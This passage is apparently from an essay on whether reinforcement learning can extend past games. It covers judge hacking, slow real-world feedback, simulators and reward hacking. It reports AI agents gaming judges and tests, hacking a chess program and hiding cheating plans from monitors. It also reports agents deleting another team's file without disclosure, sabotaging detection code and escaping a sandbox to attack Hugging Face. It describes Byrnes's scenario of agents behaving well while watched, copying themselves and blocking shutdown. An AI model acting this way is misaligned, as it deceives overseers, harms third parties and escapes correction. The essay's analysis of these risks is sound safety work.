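Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's was an effective defence. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the solution. But a judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject a correct answer it couldn't have found, which gives up the supposed advantage of judging over solving. The defence worked for Zhou because the judge could solve most of the problems when allowed to reason, but it offers little help with problems the judge can't solve.

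A larger judge can keep a model's accuracy from collapsing, but the model may still learn very little from it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) paired two small models with judges of different sizes on similar problems. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept every answer. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy stayed at 33%. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings, a change within the range of chance. When Wang instead rewarded the larger of the two models for correct answers, it gained 5.4 points.

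### Whether a model can surpass its judge

At least one model has surpassed its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on contest-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in training.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
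|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Best result when training on the judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| Best result when a critic also advised the judge | 74.7% |
| Best result when training on correct answers | 77.3% |

The trained model started slightly below the judge and finished well above it. This resembles the early rounds of the invented example, in which a judge that makes many errors still favours correct answers. The trained model was also the more capable of the two to begin with, so the judge may mainly have drawn out ability it already had.

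Without a critic, the model lost its lead as its accuracy peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. It began to insert comments in the judge's voice, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. A developer without the correct answers to measure accuracy wouldn't have known when to stop training.

The critic was the same model in a second role, and it earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. This makes the training a game between two opponents, as in Go. Accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers had to train the critic alongside the solver, because fixed critics helped no more than having none. But a learned judge still decides the winner, and the critic can exploit it too. Before the researchers limited the length of its objections, the critic won almost every exchange by writing long ones. Even when they rewarded a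 critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

Elasky and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested critics without training them. A critic improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles in three of five pairs of models. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

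Judges can also improve during training, as Moonshot's did. DeepSeek's mathematical judge learned from newly graded proofs as the solver improved, and it helped the system reach gold-medal level. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a critic that learns alongside an agent, and the critic's advice became more useful late in training. *CARE* (2026) revises the rubric instead, rewriting criteria that a model has learned to exploit and adding new ones for faults the rubric didn't cover.

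All these methods need some evidence that the judge was wrong. In their talk on self-play, Liu and colleagues note that a weak verifier can train a strong solver, but the usual methods have no step that turns the stronger solver into a stronger verifier. *Sci-CoE* (2026) attempts this for science questions by training one model as both solver and verifier, at first with some known answers and later without any. The later training can't correct a misconception that both roles share, just as a majority vote can't correct an error that most of a model's answers share. Moonshot took its outside evidence from verifiable tasks, which helps with other tasks only if skill at judging carries over to them.

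Unlike Go's scoring rules, which never have to improve, a judge has to keep finding its own errors at least as fast as the model finds them. The evidence so far supports a limited version of the reply. When the judge can inspect the steps of an answer, a model can become modestly better than the judge, and a critic can help the model keep that lead. Nobody has shown that the lead can keep growing without correct answers or people to fix the judge's errors.

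Kenton and colleagues could measure the lead only because mathematics has definite answers. They expect persuasive arguments to be harder to distinguish from sound ones in subjective work. If a model's legal strategies or business plans became better than its judge could recognise, the judge's scores wouldn't show the improvement. The best evidence would be the results of using those strategies or plans.

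## Tasks with no simulator and slow feedback

A developer who can't trust a judge to evaluate a plan can have the agent carry it out and see what happens. But the result may take months, and the agent can rarely go back and try something else. AlphaGo Zero had neither problem because a fast program could play out any game.

### How many attempts fit into a year

An episode is one complete attempt, from the starting state to the final reward. The table shows how many episodes fit into a year if each begins when the last one ends. The last column shows how long it would take to act, see the result and update the policy 10,400 times, the number of training steps DeepSeek-R1-Zero took. The Go duration assumes 200 moves at AlphaGo Zero's 0.4 seconds each, and the other durations are illustrative.

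| Episode | Time until the result | Consecutive episodes per year | Time for 10,400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Go | 80 seconds | 394,000 | 10 days |
| Short software task | 10 minutes | 52,600 | 72 days |
| Long software task | 8 hours | 1,095 | 9.5 years |
| Business decision | 6 months | 2 | 5,200 years |
| Drug trial | 3 years | One every three years | 31,000 years |

Running many copies at once gives more episodes but doesn't shorten the wait for feedback. With 10,000 machines, a developer could finish 11 million eight-hour software tasks in a year, twice the number of answers R1-Zero wrote, but in only 1,095 rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) make the same point about computing power in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models choose experiments. Running for longer gives a researcher more rounds of results to learn from, whereas adding chips only increases the number of experiments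 in each round.

The last column is a rough guide, since larger batches can replace some rounds. A developer can also start new episodes before the old ones finish, but the results will then come from an out-of-date policy. Even if the time fell a hundredfold, business decisions would still take 52 years. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, whether it took a minute or a year.

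### Decisions that nobody can replay

AlphaGo Zero's search could try a bad move and take it back. A coding agent has similar freedom if the developer can restore its computer to an earlier state. But no agent can take back an email to a customer, a public announcement or a dose of medicine. Companies therefore have good reason to require human approval for risky actions, but this requirement also prevents some of the experiments an agent would learn from.

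GRPO also has trouble without a reset, because it compares several attempts at the same problem. Eight copies of a model can attempt the same theorem, but they can't all negotiate the same merger with the same seller. Comparing eight different mergers mixes the agent's skill with its luck in the deals it got. A value function could correct for this by predicting what each deal could be expected to earn, but training it would take records of many similar deals.

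Long projects also make it hard to tell which choices mattered. Suppose a project involves 1,000 independent choices, each equally likely to add one unit of profit or subtract one. Changing one choice from bad to good adds 2 units, while the other 999 make the total vary by about √999, or 32. If half of *N* projects made the good choice, the standard error of the measured difference is

2 × 32 / √*N*

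The difference is twice its standard error when *N* is about 4,000. AlphaGo Zero played 4,000 games in under four minutes, but a firm that finishes two projects a year would need 2,000 years to complete that many. This estimate is pessimistic, because the same projects could provide evidence about all 1,000 choices if those choices recurred. A language model also already knows a lot about business. With a simulator, the developer could copy the project at the moment of the choice and try both options, so differences in the earlier choices would add no noise.

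### Simulated offices and websites

One remedy is to build a copy of the workplace. WebArena, from 2023, runs working imitations of an online shop, a forum and other websites. TheAgentCompany, from 2024, simulates a software firm in which an agent browses internal sites, writes code and messages colleagues played by language models. Researchers built both as tests, but the same design works for training. A developer can run thousands of copies, reset them after every attempt, and reward the agent when, for instance, a program finds the right order in the shop's database.

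This restores most of Go's advantages for the parts of a job that happen on a screen. It doesn't reproduce slow consequences. A simulated shop can confirm that the agent changed a price, but it can't show how customers would respond unless someone supplies a model of them.

A developer could test whether the training carries over to real work by training one of two identical models in simulated offices and then giving both the same real jobs. The available evidence is less direct. OpenAI's robot hand showed that a skill learned entirely in simulation can work in the physical world, though unreliably. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work on things like documentation and formatting. Models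 have improved a lot since then, but rewarding an agent only for passing tests still doesn't train it to do the rest of the job.

Agents still struggle with realistic clutter. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on ShellBench, which gives agents short requests in workspaces full of emails, receipts, spreadsheets and calendar exports. On average, agents using leading models failed to fully complete four of every ten tasks. ShellBench doesn't measure how much training contributed to agents' performance, so they might have done even worse without practice in simulated offices.

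### Predicting the result instead of waiting for it

An agent could also practise in a world model, as MuZero did. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast. Its world model would predict how each suggestion might change the user's heart rate, sleep and later conversations, so the assistant could compare the suggestions without trying both.

Small errors add up over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it predicts a whole 100-step sequence correctly only 37% of the time. An agent trained against the model may also learn to exploit its mistakes, much as an adversary exploited KataGo's.

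Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well language models can predict the results of machine-learning experiments. They gave each model a description of an experiment, along with the scores of earlier ones, and asked it to predict the next score. On 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by October 2030, which would save a lot of computing power. But AI research has unusually good records and quick results to learn from, so predicting how a competitor will react to a new product is probably much harder.

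### Learning from deployment

Real users can supply episodes in enormous numbers. Cursor, a company whose code editor suggests a programmer's next edit, described a system of this kind in 2025. In a simplified version of its reward, the model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

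0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor could release a new version and collect enough data for the next update in about two hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This worked because programmers respond within seconds and a bad suggestion does them almost no harm. An agent that advises companies on hiring might also handle thousands of cases a day, but it would take a year to learn which recruits did well. If its policy were bad, it would have given poor advice in hundreds of thousands of cases by then.

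### Current results on longer and less tidy work

If RL improves general skills such as planning, developers may not need an environment for every job. Recent results on realistic work are relevant, although none isolates the effect of RL.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

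That is very fast progress on paid work with no single right answer, and it is strong evidence against the view that AI is improving only at mathematics and code. But developers also changed pretraining, human examples and the agents' tools during those 13 months, so the rise doesn't show how much RL contributed, or whether any skill transferred from checkable tasks. The index also doesn't involve slow feedback, because reviewers assess a finished file without waiting to find out whether the product sells.

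OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from better delegation.

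EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If RL with verifiers explained most of the agents' ability, one might expect the coding rate to be higher, because a program can test code for correctness and speed. But the coding tasks may be harder.

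### Choosing experiments

TasteVal tests something closer to judgement. In each of its eight tasks, a model proposes experiments on a machine-learning problem and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert on each task. If the expert takes 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

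Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the laboratories may not yet train models directly for research judgement, and that it may be improving as a by-product of general ability. If so, TasteVal is some of the best evidence that training on other things can improve research judgement, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from RL or better pretraining.

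Training directly on these tasks would be possible but expensive. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and could last five days. At that price, it would cost about $1.5 billion to run as many attempts as R1-Zero made. A developer could get more from each attempt by also rewarding the intermediate experiments, since scoring usually takes under ten minutes.

Most research has no such score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used to check progress, so the model had to devise its own measure. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with had seen their scores. Still, the result suggests that models depend heavily on a clear signal of progress, even for work they do well.

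TasteVal also supplies the question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. That comparison penalizes a good idea nobody else had, as human raters might have penalized AlphaGo's move 37.

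### Learning that continues after release

Most language models' parameters stop changing when the developer releases them, though an agent can keep notes on a client and read them before the next job. Continual learning means that the agent keeps improving from experience. Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm broadly enough that an agent can adapt either by updating its parameters or by using feedback in its context. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of long meetings, but a skill that takes thousands of attempts to acquire is harder to write down.

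Continual learning can't make a contract end sooner, but an agent can learn before it ends. In temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton developed in the 1980s, the agent learns from changes in its own predictions. The error after each step is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is any immediate reward, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the values of the old and new states, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent gives a client a 70% chance of renewing a contract, worth a reward of 1, and lowers this to 40% after an angry phone call. With γ close to 1, the error is about −0.3, so the agent can learn from the call months before the contract ends. This works only if the predictions are reasonably accurate, which ultimately requires some completed contracts to learn from.

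Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis gives a reason to keep learning even after long training. If the world is always too complex for an agent to represent fully, the agent can do better by tracking its present circumstances than by settling on one fixed policy. Suppose a quantity alternates between +1 for 100 days and −1 for 100 days. The best fixed prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 1. An agent that predicts yesterday's value is wrong only on the day of a switch, when it is off by 2, so its average squared error is 4 / 100, or 0.04. An agent that understood the cause of the switches could do better still, but the hypothesis implies there will always be causes it can't model.

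The main technical obstacle to continual learning is that networks lose old skills as they learn new ones. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says the ideas behind continual backprop can fix this. The algorithm regularly resets a small number of little-used units in the network. Its original purpose was to keep a network able to learn new things, which is related to remembering old ones but is a different problem.

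### A brake on self-improvement

Silver and Sutton say the slowness of drug trials and other physical tests may be a safety benefit, because it could act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

Slow feedback is much less of a constraint in AI research itself, where many experiments take hours and run on computers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

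When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation too. It assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in frontier research as in tasks that run on one chip. Training a frontier model can occupy a huge cluster for months, so AI research also has some slow episodes. Better judgement can reduce the number of large runs a laboratory needs, but the next round of learning still has to wait for the remaining runs to finish.

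Slow feedback is a bigger constraint in medicine, but it limits the speed of each trial more than the number of drugs that succeed. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise the success rate from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

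## Measured rewards that miss the goal

Rewarding an agent for real results avoids the errors of a learned judge, but the agent may still score well without producing what its user wanted. This can't happen in Go, because the rules define winning by the score and a player has no further aim. Profit, exam results and passed tests are stand-ins for something people care about more. A company can raise this year's profit by neglecting maintenance, and a pupil can pass an exam by memorising the answers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes AI agents that pass test tasks by finding information they wouldn't have in the real work the tests imitate.

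AlphaZero also couldn't interfere with the scoring, since legal moves were its only actions. An agent that plays chess by typing commands on a computer can take many other actions. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to win against Stockfish, which it had no chance of beating fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that o3 never won by playing chess and hacked the game's software in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board.

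### A fitness agent that finds shortcuts

One of the rewards Silver and Sutton propose is for a user who asks an agent to "improve my fitness". It combines the user's resting heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, but a simple one might be

*r* = steps / 1,000 + hours of sleep + (70 − resting heart rate) / 2

The table shows what five plans would earn, with invented numbers.

| What the agent gets the user to do | Steps per day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward |
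|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5,000 | 6.5 | 70 | 11.5 |
| Take a daily walk | 8,000 | 7 | 68 | 16 |
| Follow a full training plan | 11,000 | 7.5 | 60 | 23.5 |
| Take sleeping pills and beta blockers | 5,000 | 9 | 50 | 24 |
| Tape the step counter to a paint shaker | 60,000 | 6.5 | 70 | 66.5 |

An agent that can think of only the first three plans chooses the training plan, and the user gets fitter. A more inventive agent considers all five and chooses the paint shaker. Stronger optimisation widens the gap between the measurement and the goal because an agent that searches further is more likely to find a plan that scores well for the wrong reason. Such plans can score highest because they skip the hard work of achieving the goal.

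The developer could stop counting steps beyond 10,000. The paint shaker would then score only 16.5 and the training plan 22.5, so the agent would switch to the pills, which slow the heart and lengthen sleep without making anyone fitter. The formula also gives no weight to sore knees or evenings with friends, so the agent would cause any amount of knee pain or give up any number of those evenings for a little more sleep.

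### Letting the user correct the reward

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal wouldn't do whatever its user wants. They suggest that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world, choosing and combining signals to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback then corrects the network. In a simplified version, the reward is

*r* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + …

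where each *g* is a grounded signal and each *w* is its weight. The agent looks for the policy π(*w*) that earns the most reward with the current weights. Meanwhile, the system adjusts the weights to maximise *F*(π(*w*)), the user's satisfaction with the results. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because one search runs inside another.

Suppose the fitness agent has settled on the pills and the user complains of dizziness. The system might respond by halving the weight on heart rate. The pills then score 19 and the training plan 20, so the agent switches to the plan. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data, here one complaint, can direct a large amount of learning, here from months of measurements.

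On a DeepMind podcast, Silver applied the idea to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He said a system that responded to human distress would change its mix of signals once the paperclips began to upset people. He added that getting this right and making it safe would take an enormous amount of research.

### Why feedback may not be enough

Steven Byrnes, who researches the motivations of RL agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that these agents will become extremely capable. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for steering the agents would fail. User feedback is also a measurement, and an agent can improve it by influencing the user. The fitness agent could convince its user that dizziness is a sign of progress. Byrnes's own examples are more extreme, such as an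 agent that forces its user to exercise forever and prevents anyone from switching it off.

Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting rewards something dangerous. Byrnes compares a system that chooses among a hundred signals to a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Developers currently fix bad rewards by trial and error: they train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and make them a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to foresee correction and plan around it. Such an agent might behave well while its developers were watching and copy itself to a computer they didn't control. Developers using trial and error correct a mistake only after it has happened, so the method can't protect against a mistake that nobody can undo.

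The value function makes this worse. An agent has to evaluate a new plan before carrying it out, so it relies on predicted reward, which is least reliable for plans unlike any it has tried. KataGo misjudged the ring attack in much this way, but the only result was a lost game. If an agent's plan includes rewriting its own reward function, the real reward may never correct the mistaken prediction.

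Byrnes's argument is strongest for agents that learn nearly everything by RL, the kind Silver's company intends to build. He thinks the apparent kindness of 2025's language models is real, if limited, evidence of good behaviour, because the models inherit human habits from pretraining. Human data may therefore make an agent safer even when the agent doesn't need it to become skilled. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody has a convincing plan for one.

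### Replies to Byrnes

One reply is that developers must curb reward hacking to make useful agents. A company won't keep paying for a coding agent that deletes failing tests. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post leaned towards thinking that extreme capabilities require solving most reward hacking, in which case the same tools would be available for safety.

Byrnes agreed with part of this. He expected developers to fix the dishonesty of models like o3 soon, because they can penalize flagrant lying as easily as a wrong answer. But he worried about later systems in which RL plays a much larger role. The disagreement is about whether the methods that remove visible cheating would also work on an agent that conceals it. Developers face much less pressure from customers to fix failures that customers don't notice.

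Another option is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent would then have little reason to seek control over its user's life, but it also could not plan months of training, which was one of the main attractions of learning from experience.

### How often current agents cheat

If commercial pressure is enough, cheating should become rarer as developers improve their models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios, some from Gray Swan and the rest from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

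| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The newer Claude and Gemini models cheated much less than the older ones, though the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). This difference supports the reply to Byrnes, at least for cheating that a tester can recognise.

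Other tests found more cheating, even among the leading companies' models. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a language model to monitor cybersecurity tests for runs in which agents broke the rules. In July 2026 it found rule-breaking in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

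Ambiguous instructions explain some of the cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would measure its own ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, the model used no engine in five further games.

Clearer instructions don't always reduce cheating, however. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after receiving these instructions.

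Rejecting a cheat also does little to stop other agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents and told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Correction by trial and error therefore has to reach every agent that saw the mistake, as well as the one that made it.

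### How training on code teaches cheating

RL can turn a rare cheat into a habit. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a programming task cheat and always pass the tests, while honest attempts pass with probability *s*. If the developer keeps the passing attempts and trains the model to reproduce their mix of honest work and cheating, then after *n* rounds

odds of cheating = (1 / 99) · (1 / *s*)ⁿ

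With *s* = 90%, cheating takes 44 rounds to make up half of all attempts. With *s* = 5%, it makes up 17% of attempts after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three. Real models also get better at honest work during training, which slows the spread of cheating. But the example shows why cheating has the greatest advantage on very hard tasks, including those a developer would use to take a model beyond human ability.

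OpenAI observed this kind of learning in 2025, when it trained a reasoning model to pass programming tests. The model learned to end the test program early or skip tests, and its written reasoning often included the plan to do so, which a second model could detect. OpenAI then tried penalizing reasoning that contained such plans. With enough training, the model continued to cheat, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

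Google found similar behaviour in a small training run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

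If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. This is a small-scale example of Byrnes's objection, because the penalty was meant to correct bad behaviour but mostly removed the evidence of it.

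Learning to cheat can also lead to worse behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model on descriptions of ways to cheat, then used RL to train it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

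If skills spread from checkable tasks to other work, as short timelines require, these experiments suggest that bad habits can spread too.

### A limit on ability and a safety problem

Reward hacking limits ability because training does little to teach a model the task if it can earn the reward by cheating. It also makes models look more capable than they are. Without anti-cheating instructions, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix this, and the best models' low rates of reward hacking in Gray Swan's test suggest that they can.

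AI companies have less reason to act when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated no more often.

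Reward hacking is therefore a limit on ability and a safety problem, and progress on the first doesn't guarantee progress on the second. It also weakens the comparison with Go, where the scoring never had to change. Outside games, a reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one, so developers must keep improving the measurement as the agent improves. This is a small burden when a program can check the whole goal, as Lean can for a correctly stated theorem. Elsewhere, progress depends on people noticing what the measurement missed, so agents are again partly limited by human judgment, a limit that Silver and Sutton hoped grounded rewards would remove.
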